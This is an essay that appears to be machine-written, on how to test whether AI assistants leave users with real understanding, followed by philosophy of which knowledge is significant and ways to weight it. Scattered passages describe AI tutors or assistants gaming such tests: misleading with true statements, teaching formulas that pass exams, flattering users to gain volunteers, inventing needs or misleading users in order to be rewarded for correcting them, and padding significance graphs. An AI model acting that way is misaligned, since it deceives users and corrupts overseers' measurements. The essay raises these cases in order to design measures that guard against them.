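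Some participants could ask a chatbot questions before the test. When they asked something that the explanation couldn't answer, the chatbot told them so, explained why and showed them another explanation that could. Their overall score was 76%. They also did better than the others on the answerable questions, at 80%, so they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. But the chatbot had taught them the distinction that the test rewarded, and they spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without the chatbot.

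Users of an ordinary assistant could take a similar test. They might see several new requests and be asked which ones the assistant is likely to get wrong, or what it would need to know before it could answer. For instance, if a patient asks only what a positive screening result means, the assistant can't work out the chance of disease without knowing how common the disease is. These questions test whether people can supervise the assistant rather than whether they know the subject, because someone can correctly predict that a bank's AI will reject an applicant without knowing whether it should.

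### Judging an explanation by an exam

*True understanding comes from passing exams*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the problem that a true statement can mislead. For example, an AI might truthfully report that a plan will reduce cancer without adding that this is because everyone will be dead. The post proposes a test in which the AI explains to a person what it has learned, and the person then answers one question drawn at random from an enormous set. The AI earns a reward if the answer is right.

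Several rules make cheating harder. The AI isn't told which question will come up, and the set is too large to memorise. Half the answers are yes and half are no, so the AI can't succeed by teaching people always to say no. A second AI rewrites technical questions in plain words, but it isn't shown the new evidence or the conversation, so it can't hint at the answer. The exam takes place without warning, and only occasionally to save time.

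The scheme guards better against memorised answers than against memorised methods. Suppose the exam consists of screening problems that vary in how common the disease is, how many cases the test finds and how many false alarms it gives. With 50 possible values for each, there are 125,000 problems. Nobody will memorise them all, but the AI can teach a formula that solves every one, and a person can apply it without knowing why it works. A commenter on the post worried similarly that the AI might compress the answers into something that isn't understanding. Another replied that people would have to use the compressed version in their heads, and that understanding helps them do that. This doesn't rule out the formula, so the exam would need different kinds of question as well as different numbers.

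It is also unclear who should write the exam. One commenter pointed out that questions covering everything the AI has learned would mostly be about differences that don't matter to people, so someone could pass and still have missed the one important change. The post's author agreed that this was a problem. Another commenter suggested having a third AI set questions that are hard but not impossible, although hard questions can still be unimportant.

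Marking is also a problem because the AI's own updated beliefs determine which answers count as right. If the AI is wrong, people who have absorbed its mistake will pass. Arithmetic can independently check the answer to a screening problem, but there is no comparable check on whether a new drug will work.

Exams are most convincing when the questions come from someone who knows what the person being tested has to decide and gains nothing from a high score. If a patient is considering a biopsy, a doctor might ask her what her positive result means and what further result would change her decision. The developer and the AI both benefit from easy questions. The patient has no reason to make the questions easy, but she can't ask about a risk she has never heard of.

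### Researchers who work with AI

There may be nobody who can write an exam to test the understanding of a researcher at the edge of a field. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They based their argument on a review of about 100 publications, according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*, and did not test scientists.

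Messeri and Crockett describe illusions of depth, breadth and objectivity. According to the online magazine Huxley, people with an illusion of depth mistake the AI's knowledge for their own, and an illusion of breadth arises when research drifts towards whatever AI can test. A researcher with an illusion of objectivity treats the tool as neutral and overlooks the choices built into it. The checks in the table are untested proposals and do not come from Messeri and Crockett.

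| Illusion | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Depth | With the tool closed, the researcher explains how the data lead to the conclusion and predicts how it would change if one step were different. A colleague then changes that step and reruns the analysis. |
| Breadth | The researcher lists the questions worth studying before opening the tool. Months later, a colleague looks at which ones the researcher dropped, and whether the reason was scientific or only that the tool couldn't handle them. |
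| Objectivity | The researcher names a choice the tool made that a competent colleague might have made differently. They redo the work with the other choice and see whether the conclusion survives. |

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows what the check on depth might reveal. The researchers asked 20 professionals to use an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to invent a stand-in. When participants did not intervene, the agent tended to build the stand-in from the same information it then used to make the predictions. This is like defining likely leavers as people who work late, then finding that working late predicts leaving. The resulting models can appear more than 90% accurate even though their predictions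 are meaningless.

Of the 20 participants, 15 produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident, but independent ratings of their work were no higher. Because the sample was small, Ma and colleagues treat the findings as hypotheses. Their design is still worth copying, because participants also had to improve a flawed plan and assess a notebook without AI, which tests whether people can spot weak work they didn't produce.

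Checking a research report's facts and citations would not be enough. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a history report in which every citation is genuine and supports its claim, but the main causal argument repeats another historian's and ignores the evidence against it. Jing wants the published record to let readers trace an interpretation back to its materials and see what would lead its author to withdraw it. A tester can also ask the researcher directly, "What finding would make you give this up?" Someone who has only read the AI's summary will probably find that hard to answer.

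Counting what researchers produce is easier but less informative. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) describes people who keep asking an AI for more explanations and never write anything, and proposes dividing a session's output by the effort put into the inquiry. The formula measures effort relative to each person's own average, so an ordinary session scores about zero and a quieter one scores below zero, and dividing by such numbers gives meaningless results. Even a corrected version would reward a researcher for pasting in pages of AI text. Adhikari's other proposed measure, the gap between what people think they know and what they do know, is more useful here.

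### Learning from a system that knows more

When an AI is better than any human expert, its knowledge may be new to the whole field. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four of the world's best chess players some knowledge from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that correspond to a plan of play. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and another AI that did not know it could learn to use it. They then turned these patterns into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side.

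The grandmasters tried to find the best moves, then saw what AlphaZero had chosen. Afterwards, their moves matched its choices more often. They received examples but no verbal lesson, a method that suits knowledge nobody has yet put into words. The test measured how well they could use the idea, and their comments suggested that they also understood the plans.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that people can learn from such a system. Four exceptional players are a tiny sample, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of learning the new concepts from the effect of practising this kind of puzzle. Matching AlphaZero's moves is also a good measure only because AlphaZero is known to be so strong. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there than at the frontier of science or medicine. If doctors learned to match an AI's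 diagnoses, testers would still have to wait to find out which patients were ill.

Testing the ideas on another AI first could be useful outside chess, because it spares experts from studying material that nobody can learn from. It can't replace the test on people, since an AI may pick up patterns that humans can't.

### Whom to test, and how often

A developer can't question every user after every session. Suppose it tests one session in 20, with one question each time. A thousand sessions then yield 50 answers, and if 64% are right, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 1,000 answers, or about 20,000 sessions. A popular assistant would reach that number quickly, but a specialised research tool might never reach it.

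The sessions also have to be a fair sample. If the assistant asks for volunteers at the end, people who feel they did well are more likely to agree, so a version that flatters its users will get more volunteers. Developers should ask for consent before assigning users a version, and then choose the sessions at random.

Consent is harder when the questions come from the user's own work. Someone's code or draft contract may be confidential, and a language model has to read it to write the questions. Asking for consent also warns people that a test may come. Balepur and colleagues did not tell students about the questions or the second task in advance, and only 16% said afterwards that they had expected to extend their code. The students could instead earn the same course credit from another assignment of equal length. In ordinary use, people could reasonably agree once to occasional tests and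 be free to skip any of them. Employers should not see individual results, since workers who fear for their jobs have a strong incentive to look up the answers.

Balepur and colleagues' study took about two hours, which is acceptable for paid participants or students earning credit but not for someone trying to finish a website. Asking only one question per session limits the burden on users.

### People who only want the result

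Many users will reasonably object to any test. People hire accountants so that they don't have to learn tax law, and one of Balepur's students asked what the point of learning was when the AI could do the building. Balepur and colleagues accept that finishing quickly may be enough for a personal project made for fun. If an assistant gives such a user a working website and no lesson, the user's low comprehension score isn't evidence that the assistant failed.

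The objection is weaker when someone is responsible for the work. Balepur and colleagues point out that people need to understand their code if the AI becomes unavailable, if they have to explain it to others, or if they want to prevent a disaster such as a deleted database. Someone who asks an agent for a birthday website can safely ignore how it works, but someone who asks for a clinic's booking system should at least know where it stores patients' details and how to undo a change. A fair test would cover only those things, not the rest of the code.

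Asking people at the start whether they want to learn or just want the result would respect their choice, but their answers may not be reliable. Ma and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. One student in Balepur's study rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite believing that skipping the review would do harm in the long run.

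A developer that exempts people who only want the result also has to identify them before the session begins. Otherwise, an assistant that taught someone nothing could improve its record by persuading them that they never wanted to learn.

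## Why counting facts fails, and what makes some knowledge significant

A score that gives one mark for every right answer ignores the fact that some knowledge matters more, so a tutor could raise the score by teaching many facts that nobody needs. Testers already make this distinction when they ask the owner of a clinic's booking system about patients' details rather than about every line of code.

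Philosophers disagree about what makes one piece of knowledge worth more than another. Three truths are useful for comparing their answers:

- Grain of sand A is 3 millimetres from grain of sand B.
- Stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity.
- Mia is allergic to peanuts. (Mia is an invented child, and it is her mother who knows this.)

### The trivial-truths argument

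Many philosophers have held that inquiry aims at truth, and that the more truth a body of beliefs contains, the better it is as knowledge. The usual objection is the trivial-truths argument. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, quotes several versions. In one, Michael DePaul compares two equally large sets of beliefs. The first consists of a well-established scientific theory and all the evidence for it. The second consists of justified true beliefs about simple sums and whatever is passing through our minds. DePaul suspects that most of us would call the first set better as knowledge, not just more useful. Since both sets contain the same number of true beliefs, he concludes that truth is not the only thing that gives beliefs this kind of value.

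William Alston reports the argument that if we wanted only to multiply truths, there would be no better use of our time than memorising telephone directories. To avoid this, he limits the goal to truths about matters that interest us or are important to us. Susan Haack points out that the two parts of such a goal can conflict, because truths are much easier to get if we don't mind their being trivial.

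Someone who measures the distance between two grains of sand has learned a trivial truth, and perhaps that is worth a little. The argument is only that the truth about stars is worth more to know, and that truth cannot explain the difference, since both are equally true.

### Treanor's reply

Treanor imagines two doors, one hiding the truth about sand and the other the truth about stars. Anybody who wanted knowledge would open the second. He then imagines that the first door hides the truth that a man called Affan has a daughter, and the second hides the truth that Affan has a daughter and a son. Anybody would again choose the second, but since there is more truth behind it, this choice doesn't show that they want something besides truth.

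Treanor denies that the second door hides two truths joined by "and" while the sentences about sand and stars express only one each. Anyone who learns the sentence about stars learns that stars form, that they form from clouds of molecular hydrogen, and that those clouds have collapsed. We could rewrite the sentence about sand as three claims: A is a grain of sand, B is a grain of sand, and A is 3 millimetres from B. Adding that A exists and that B exists makes five. The grammar doesn't settle whether we should count one truth, three or five.

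A single word can contain as much information as a whole sentence. Bertrand Russell said that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. A German speaker who uses the word *Anschlusstreffer* knows no less than an English speaker who has to say "a goal that brings a football team within one of its opponents". Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs in the bottle, though swigs are roughly the same size and sentences vary more in how much they contain.

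The trivial-truths argument therefore needs two truths that contain the same amount of truth, one of which is better to know. DePaul matched only the number of beliefs, and one belief can contain more truth than another. *The Measure of Knowledge* (Treanor 2013) compares inquiry to gold mining. Miners prefer nuggets to flakes, and large veins to nuggets, but nobody infers from this that they want something other than gold. Treanor concludes that the argument fails, although he allows that its conclusion could still be right.

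This reply weakens the argument but doesn't show that the truth about stars contains more truth than the one about sand. Miners can weigh their gold, so to complete the comparison, Treanor needs a way to measure how much truth each contains.

### Counting truths

The most obvious measure is the number of truths a person knows, but that number can depend on how the truths are divided into sentences. Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* compares the tourist pamphlet for Dirleton Castle in Scotland, which has 37 sentences, with the *Encyclopedia Britannica*. Someone who learned the whole encyclopedia would clearly learn more than someone who learned the pamphlet. If a publisher printed the encyclopedia as one sentence, the pamphlet would have 37 times as many sentences, but nobody would think it contained 37 times as much truth.

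We might try to break sentences down into the smallest possible truths and count those. Russell, Wittgenstein and other early twentieth-century philosophers hoped that such an analysis was possible. "Francis is a bachelor" would become "Francis is adult, male and unmarried", and each part would be broken down further until it could not be divided. Treanor considers the existence of these smallest truths wild speculation. He also doubts that ordinary sentences contain so many smaller truths. A visitor who learns from the pamphlet that the castle is made of sandstone does not learn everything true of sandstone.

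Counting the facts a person doesn't know also fails if there are infinitely many truths, as most philosophers would grant. Everyone is then ignorant of infinitely many of them, and learning a few thousand does not reduce that number, so by this count an adult is as ignorant as she was at ten.

A defender of counting could count only what people know, which may well be finite. Treanor responds by imagining two extraordinarily intelligent men. Smith travels the world and learns everything in a 30-volume encyclopedia. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, repeatedly pulling out a tape measure and memorising the reading, such as around 43 inches on pull number 25,234,344. He works so fast that he learns one truth about his tape measure for every smallest truth Smith learns. Jones ends up with as many truths as Smith but is still almost completely ignorant.

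Counting is harder to defend when the knowledge is about a single subject. One could insist that Jones knows as much as Smith and that his knowledge is merely dull, but a similar claim is less believable in an example from *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error* (Treanor, 2019). Charlie knows that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, that about 500,000 people live there, and that it began as a medieval city around a castle. Zachary knows equally many truths about Edinburgh: it is not the number 5, it is not the number 6, Genghis Khan never visited it, and it would not fit on the head of a pin. For all Zachary knows, Edinburgh could be a galaxy, so it would be very strange to say that he knows as much about it as Charlie does.

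Perhaps we should measure what people can do instead. Learning the encyclopedia would help someone cope with a huge range of situations, whereas reading the pamphlet would help them find the way from the castle's pantry to its kitchen. Treanor objects that abilities are no easier to count than truths, and that people can do more because they know more, not the other way round. He is objecting to equating knowledge with ability, not to using ability as evidence of what people know.

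### Distance and similarity

Truths also differ in how much they rule out. A "possible world" is a complete way that things could have been. If somebody doesn't know whether the number of threads in Treanor's shirt is odd or even, the worlds she can't rule out are almost exactly like the actual one. If she doesn't know whether electrons exist, some of those worlds are very different from it. Treanor considers measuring a person's knowledge by the most remote world that fits everything she knows. The closer that world is to the actual one, the more she knows. By this measure, learning about electrons adds much more to her knowledge than learning about the threads, which adds almost nothing, and knowledge about stars counts for more than knowledge about sand.

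This measure gives absurd results for mathematics, however. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so learning one rules out no worlds and would not count as learning. The same goes for working out the consequences of what one already knows. In the screening example, the numbers of sick and healthy people who test positive determine how likely a positive result is to be right. A learner who knew those numbers and then worked out the answer would have gained nothing by this measure, although tests of understanding are meant to detect exactly that step. Treanor adds that nobody has a clear account of the distance between worlds, and that attempts to give one rely on how similar the worlds are.

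He therefore proposes similarity as the measure. People know more when their picture of the world, counting only the parts they know, is more like the world. An incomplete picture can still be a good likeness. A portrait of Genghis Khan doesn't show whom he loved or whether he ever tasted spearmint, but one portrait can still be more like him than another. Charlie's picture of Edinburgh is much more like the city than Zachary's. Mathematics and worked-out consequences can also add to knowledge, because an incomplete picture may lack them.

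Treanor admits that this moves the problem elsewhere, because similarity is itself poorly understood. Nelson Goodman argued that any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. Two apples may both come from McIntosh trees, and both have a volume of less than a billion cubic light years, but only the first fact makes them much alike. Goodman suggested that we would have to look at the *important* properties, and he thought importance varied with every change of context and interest. Treanor acknowledges that this would leave his own view worse off than the one he set out to replace. Alston made only the value of knowledge depend on our interests, but if Goodman is right, Treanor's use of similarity makes the amount of knowledge depend on them too.

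Treanor hopes to avoid this by holding that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone cares about. Even in a universe without people, electrons would resemble one another because of their negative charge, while things that are either negatively charged or citrus fruits would still form an arbitrary group. That is plausible for electrons, but it is much less clear that the important properties of a contract or a friendship are more natural than the unimportant ones.

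Mia's allergy is a problem for this account. It concerns one child, so learning about it hardly improves anybody's picture of the universe. It greatly improves her mother's picture of Mia, but we chose to compare that picture with Mia instead of the universe, presumably because Mia matters to her mother. Treanor could reply that the allergy is extremely useful to know about but isn't a large amount of knowledge. He distinguishes knowing more from knowing something more interesting or useful, and agrees that the latter depends on who a person is and what they want.

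### Pritchard on informative truths

Duncan Pritchard also defends truth as the fundamental value in this area. In a 2014 essay that Treanor quotes, he argues that one proposition can have "compressed within it a whole body of information", and so contain more truth than a less informative one. If so, someone who wants as much truth as possible already has a reason to prefer the truth about stars, and we need not add significance as a second value.

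Compression helps explain why the same sentence can be worth more to one person than to another. An astronomer can infer a lot from the sentence about stars, including what to look for where new ones are forming, while a child who can only recite it gets much less from it. Mia's mother can likewise infer from "allergic to peanuts" that some biscuits are dangerous and that the school needs to be told, so she can count as having a fair amount of truth on Pritchard's view.

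But extra information is not always worth having. Measuring the distance between the two grains of sand to fifteen decimal places would give far more information than "3 millimetres", yet the result hardly seems more worth knowing. To explain why, Pritchard would need to say which kinds of information count, and that is very close to the question significance was meant to answer.

### Hurka on general and explanatory knowledge

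In a lecture at Oxford, Hurka (2024) discussed whether it is good in itself to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. He thinks such knowledge has a tiny amount of value, and that knowledge is more valuable when it is more general.

Hurka is talking about what knowledge is worth for its own sake. In the first lecture of the series, he separates this from Plato's question of whether someone who knows the way to Larissa is more likely to get there than someone who merely has a true belief about it. How useful a piece of knowledge is depends on the facts of the case, but he thinks its value in itself should have a fairly simple explanation.

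Hurka distinguishes two forms of generality. A truth has intrinsic generality when it covers many objects, times and places, as the laws of motion do. Each increase in coverage has to add less value than the last, up to some limit, or a single law would be worth implausibly many particular facts. A truth has relative generality when the person who knows it has used it to explain other things she knows. Hurka thinks this second form may matter more, and it is what he means by understanding.

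He illustrates relative generality with a deliberately simple model. Each item of knowledge is worth one unit, plus one for every other item the person has used it to explain. The table applies this to someone who knows seven truths.

| How the seven truths are connected | Value |
|---|---|
| None explains any other | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| One explains the other six | 7 + (6 × 1) = 13 |
| One explains two, and each of those explains two more | 7 + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 17 |

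In the last row, the truth at the top is worth seven units because it explains all six below it, two directly and four through those two. All three people would get full marks on a quiz about the seven facts, so counting facts would not distinguish them. Hurka uses the particular numbers only to illustrate that a body of knowledge can be worth more than its parts would be separately.

The model also gives partial credit for mistakes. Suppose the belief at the top of the last structure is false, but the person had good evidence for it and for the explanations she drew from it. If a justified false belief has half the value of knowledge, this belief is worth 3.5 units instead of 7, and the whole structure is worth 13.5. Without good evidence, the belief is worth nothing and the structure falls to 10, because a failure at the top doesn't reduce the value of the knowledge below it. This suggests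 a way to score Elgin's second-grader, whose belief about evolution is false but useful.

Hurka would refine the model in two ways. An explanation is worth more when it unites different kinds of fact, as Newton's did for the motions of falling bodies and planets. More precise knowledge is also better, so it is better to know that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared than to know only that they accelerate at between 8 and 12.

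The account favours physics less heavily than it might seem to. Hurka came across a pond north of Toronto that biologists were studying in detail, and he supposes that they knew how changes in the water's temperature affected each species. Their knowledge was highly connected, even though its subject was tiny. Similarly, if Mia's mother has used the allergy to explain a rash, a frightening evening after a party, a doctor's prescription and a rule at the nursery, her knowledge of it is worth five units in the simple model. The truth about stars is worth only one unit to somebody who has never used it to explain anything, although its intrinsic generality would add something.

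Moore (2024) reports in a summary of the lectures that Hurka also suggested a special value in self-knowledge and, by extension, in explanations that concern one's relations, community or species. That would further raise the value of knowing about the allergy. But the suggestion fits badly with the rest of the account, in which a truth's significance is supposed to depend only on how far it extends and what it explains, not on what it is about.

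Treanor's worries about counting also apply to Hurka's model, because somebody has to decide what counts as one truth. The person whose single principle explains six facts scores 13. If we describe each of those facts more finely, as two facts, her score rises to 25 and she overtakes the person with 17, although neither has learned anything. If we also divide each of the other person's four lowest facts in two, his score rises to 29 and he is ahead again. The comparison is fair only if we describe both people's knowledge at the same level of detail.

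Hurka recognises that truths are hard to count, because anyone who knows that it is raining also knows that it is not the case that it is not raining, and so on for ever. He therefore sorts truths into kinds and holds that each further truth of the same kind adds little or no value. He says that deciding which truths belong together is partly a judgement of value, since it reflects the thought that varied knowledge is better than a lot of the same.

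If we treat all distances between grains of sand as one kind, the same solution keeps trivia from adding up to much value. Suppose knowing the first distance is worth one unit, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. Even a million of them are then worth less than two units in total. Some philosophers would prefer to give no value to knowledge below some threshold of significance. Hurka objects that a large number of items just below the threshold would then be worth less than a single item just above it, which he finds hard to believe.

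### Kitcher on the questions people have

For Hurka, a truth can be significant even if nobody wants to know it. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher takes nearly the opposite view in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. He argues that science aims at significant truth, and that what counts as significant depends on people's purposes and interests. He compares scientific knowledge to maps. Hikers and underground passengers need different maps of the same area, and each map is good because it leaves out what its users don't need.

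Kitcher pictures a field's priorities as a significance graph. Its points stand for items such as questions, claims, techniques and equipment, and its arrows show how one item gets its significance from another. The arrows start from questions that people care about, for practical reasons or out of curiosity. An invented graph might start with the question of how to protect children from severe allergic reactions. One arrow would lead to the question of which foods a particular child is allergic to, another from there to the reliability of a skin test, and a third to how long a nurse should wait before reading the result. The waiting time would be trivial by itself, but it matters because the answer to a question that people care about depends on it.

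The account explains well why the same truth can be trivial for one person and significant for another. Even the distance between two grains of sand could belong on a graph if engineers needed to measure how closely sand packs together to learn why slopes collapse. The truth about stars belongs on one mainly because people are curious, since few of those who wonder how stars form have any practical use for the answer.

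But interests are an unreliable basis, because people can fail to ask about what they most need to know. Before Mia's diagnosis, her mother may have been wondering about washing powder and had no interest in peanuts. In discussing which research a society should pursue, Kitcher proposes asking what people would choose after learning the relevant facts and hearing about one another's needs. That is a much better standard than what people want now, but it is much harder to apply because it depends on an ideal discussion.

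In a 2010 article on Kitcher, Matthew Brown draws instead on the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, who treated inquiry as an attempt to solve problems. Brown would connect significance with genuine problems. This fits Mia's case, because a child who keeps breaking out in hives has a genuine problem whether or not anyone has thought of peanuts. It fits less well with the question of how stars form, because not knowing the answer is a problem for astronomers but hardly for the many other people who would like to know.

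### Grimm on indifference to truth

Stephen Grimm has asked why people are completely indifferent to so many truths if truth is valuable in itself. Hurka could answer that most truths have too little value to notice. But most people wouldn't feel even slight regret at never learning how far apart two grains of sand are, so it is natural to suspect that truth in general isn't valuable in itself and that we care only about truths that answer our questions.

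That explanation leaves something out, because we still criticise people who form beliefs carelessly on subjects that don't interest them. In a 2009 essay, Grimm suggests that we do so because people depend on one another for information. A fact that is useless to the person who has it may be what somebody else needs. Babysitters, teachers and the parents of Mia's friends, for example, all rely on Mia's mother to be right about the allergy. On this view, a measure that considered only the learner's own interests would undervalue what they know.

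### The three truths compared

| Account | Sand | Stars | Mia's allergy | What a measure would use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | One truth | One truth | One truth | The number of right answers |
| Treanor | Very little knowledge | A lot | Little about the universe, a lot about Mia | How closely a person's picture matches its subject |
| Pritchard | Little, unless extra decimal places count | A lot | A fair amount | How much information a truth contains |
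| Hurka | Almost no value | High, especially for someone who explains other things with it | Moderate, because it explains several events | The structure of a person's explanations |
| Kitcher | None, unless someone's question depends on it | High for people who are curious about it | High for her family and doctors | The questions that people have |

Only the counting account ranks knowledge about sand equal to knowledge about stars. The other accounts disagree mainly about the allergy, partly because they are meant to measure different things. Treanor, Pritchard and Hurka want to know what makes a belief good as knowledge, so they can accept that the allergy is more urgent than the origin of stars without ranking it higher as knowledge. Kitcher includes practical needs in what makes knowledge significant. A developer who wants people to gain knowledge that matters to them can't leave those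 needs out, so Hurka's account is incomplete for that purpose, even if he is right about what knowledge is worth for its own sake.

Structure has a practical advantage over interests as a basis for measurement. An expert can work out which ideas in a subject explain the most without asking the learners, so a tutor could not change the answer by persuading them to care about something easier. But the reason to teach Mia's mother about allergies before astronomy comes from her situation, not from structure. Structure does help rank facts within the subject of allergies. The fact that a trace of peanut can cause a severe reaction explains why a shared knife, an unwashed table and a friend's biscuit are all dangerous, so it should count for more than the date of Mia's next appointment, even though her mother needs to know both.

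## Turning significance into weights

A significance weight is a number representing how much one piece of knowledge counts relative to another. In a hypothetical example, tutor A teaches its users 12 isolated facts and 1 principle, while tutor B teaches 4 facts and 3 principles. If every item counts as 1, A leads 13 to 7. If a principle counts as 6 and a fact as 1, A scores 12 + 6 = 18 and B scores 4 + 18 = 22, so B leads.

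If each principle has a weight of w, the scores are

A = 12 + w

B = 4 + 3w

and they are equal when w = 4. Developers should report this flip point along with the weight they used. "B leads 22 to 18" looks like a fact about the two tutors, but anyone who thinks a principle is worth only three facts should prefer A. A developer who uses a weight of 6 therefore has to explain why it should be above 4. The explanation could come from the structure of the subject, the decisions people face, the judgement of a panel or the plan of an exam.

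### Structure

A developer can weight an idea by how many other ideas depend on it. The developer lists the ideas in a subject, draws an arrow from each idea to the ones that depend on it, and scores each idea using Hurka's simple model, which gives an idea 1 point plus 1 for every idea it supports, directly or indirectly. This method assumes that knowledge is significant when it supports other knowledge.

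One idea can depend on another because people have to learn the other one first. Knowledge space theory, described in Doignon and Falmagne's *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015), is a careful way to find such prerequisites. It represents a student by the exact set of problem types she has mastered. Researchers ask experienced teachers whether a student who has just failed one type is practically certain to fail another. If failing fractions means failing ratios, and failing ratios means failing slopes, researchers can infer that failing fractions means failing slopes without asking. Teachers are less reliable when asked about a student who has failed two types, so researchers can estimate those answers from students' test results.

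Doignon and Falmagne use prerequisites to work out what a student is ready to learn, not to rank ideas. Using prerequisites as weights gives odd results, as this invented list for the screening problem shows.

| Idea | Ideas that need it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a percentage into a number of people | 4 | 5 |
| Finding how many sick people test positive | 2 | 3 |
| Finding how many healthy people test positive | 2 | 3 |
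| Working out the chance that a positive result is right | 1 | 2 |
| Predicting how that chance changes if the disease is more common | 0 | 1 |

Percentages get the highest weight and the prediction gets the lowest, even though the prediction is the best evidence of understanding. Arrows that stand for explanation give better weights. The principle that false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare explains five things: why most positive results are wrong, why the leaflet's 90% is misleading, why a positive result means more for patients with symptoms, why it means more when the disease is common, and why most of a bank's fraud alerts are mistaken. The principle therefore gets a weight of 6.

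Drawing these graphs by hand is slow, so developers have tried using language models to do it. *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (2026) describes a graph of 54 course topics and 47 links. The researchers built it with GPT-4 and discarded every link for which the model's confidence was low. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a model's links are in the right format, but not whether they are correct.

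Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, gave six models a list of maths tasks and the ones a pupil had mastered, and asked for every task the pupil was ready to try next. The models got the whole set right 61.3% of the time from descriptions alone, 62.8% when they first had to work out the prerequisites, and 96.3% when they were given the prerequisites. They were evidently much better at using prerequisites than at working them out. But some of the "right" prerequisites only reflect the order in which a curriculum teaches things, so a model that missed them may still have understood the mathematics. For the same reason, a topic can get a high weight just because the textbook puts it early.

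A tutor trained on structural weights could get its users to recite the most heavily weighted principles without being able to use them. If it also helped to draw the graph, it could raise the weights of principles that are easy to teach by adding trivial consequences to them. Testing whether users can apply the principles to new cases reduces the first problem. Someone else has to draw the graph to prevent the second.

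### Decisions

The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before making a choice. A fact that changes a choice one time in ten, and then saves 50 hours, is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 hours. In general,

V = E[max U(a) after learning] − max E[U(a)] before learning

where a is an action, U(a) is how well it turns out, E is an average over what might be true, and max picks the best action available. After learning, U(a) is the outcome the person expects in light of what she has learned.

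Suppose a researcher is choosing between two programs. The usual one fails on one dataset in ten, wasting 50 hours each time. The other never fails but takes 10 hours longer on the nine datasets where the usual one would have worked. If she doesn't know which kind of dataset she has, she loses 5 hours on average with the usual program and 9 with the other, so she picks the usual one. A fact that let her identify the kind of dataset would save her those 5 hours on average. But if the other program took only 2 hours longer, she would choose it without the fact and lose 1.8 hours on average, so the fact would save her only that much.

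To turn significance into weights, a developer lists the decisions users face, estimates how often each piece of knowledge would change one of those decisions and by how much, and subtracts the time it takes to learn. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation for AI agents, which weigh the expected benefit of asking a user a question against the mental effort of answering it. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

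The procedure assumes that knowledge is significant when it improves choices. Knowing about Mia's peanut allergy therefore gets a very large weight, while knowing cosmology gets a weight near zero for almost everyone, even people who are curious about it.

Adding up the value of separate items can also understate or overstate their combined value. A patient who learns only that 9 sick people test positive, or only that 99 healthy people do, can't work out what her own result means, but she can if she learns both numbers. If two sources give her the same information, the second adds almost nothing. Developers should therefore value related items as a set and be careful about dividing the total among them.

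An AI rewarded for giving useful information has an incentive to create needs for it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) explains mathematically how adding a separate decision increases the value of information. An AI tutor could persuade a healthy user to consider an unnecessary scan, then earn reward for explaining the risks. It could also mislead her, then earn reward for correcting her. Counting only decisions that users recorded before the session would prevent the first strategy, and testing users at the start of the session would help detect the second.

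### Judgement

People can also judge significance directly. A panel of experts or learners looks at two items at a time and chooses the one more worth knowing. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes how teachers assess work in this way, on the idea that people are better at comparing things than at giving them absolute marks. A statistical model then turns the choices into weights. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

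P = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If a panel prefers a principle to a fact in 60 of 70 comparisons, P is 6/7 and the principle's weight is 6 times the fact's. The flip point of 4 corresponds to preferring the principle 80% of the time. Seventy comparisons are too few to settle which tutor leads, because the 95% interval for the weight runs from about 3 to about 12, which includes the flip point. If the panel preferred the principle at the same rate, it would need about 190 independent comparisons to put the whole interval above 4.

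The model can also give relative weights to two items that nobody has compared directly. If judges prefer x to y three times in four and y to z two times in three, x has 3 times the weight of y and 6 times the weight of z. Choosing each new pair based on earlier answers reduces the number of comparisons needed. But *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) cites a warning from the assessment researcher Bramley that this can make the results look more reliable than they are.

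A more basic weakness is that the weights reflect how consistently judges prefer one item, not how strongly. If every judge thinks a principle is slightly more valuable than a fact, the principle wins every comparison and the model gives it an infinitely greater weight. A developer could check for this by asking the panel how many facts they would give up to keep the principle, which is the number needed to compare A and B.

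This procedure assumes that what the judges prefer is what matters, so an optimiser could raise its score by influencing the judges. A tutor that writes the descriptions could make an easy item sound profound. If its own users are the judges, it could use its sessions to persuade them that the easy items are important. Panels should therefore judge plain descriptions written by someone other than the tutor, and learners should judge before they start using it.

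### A published blueprint

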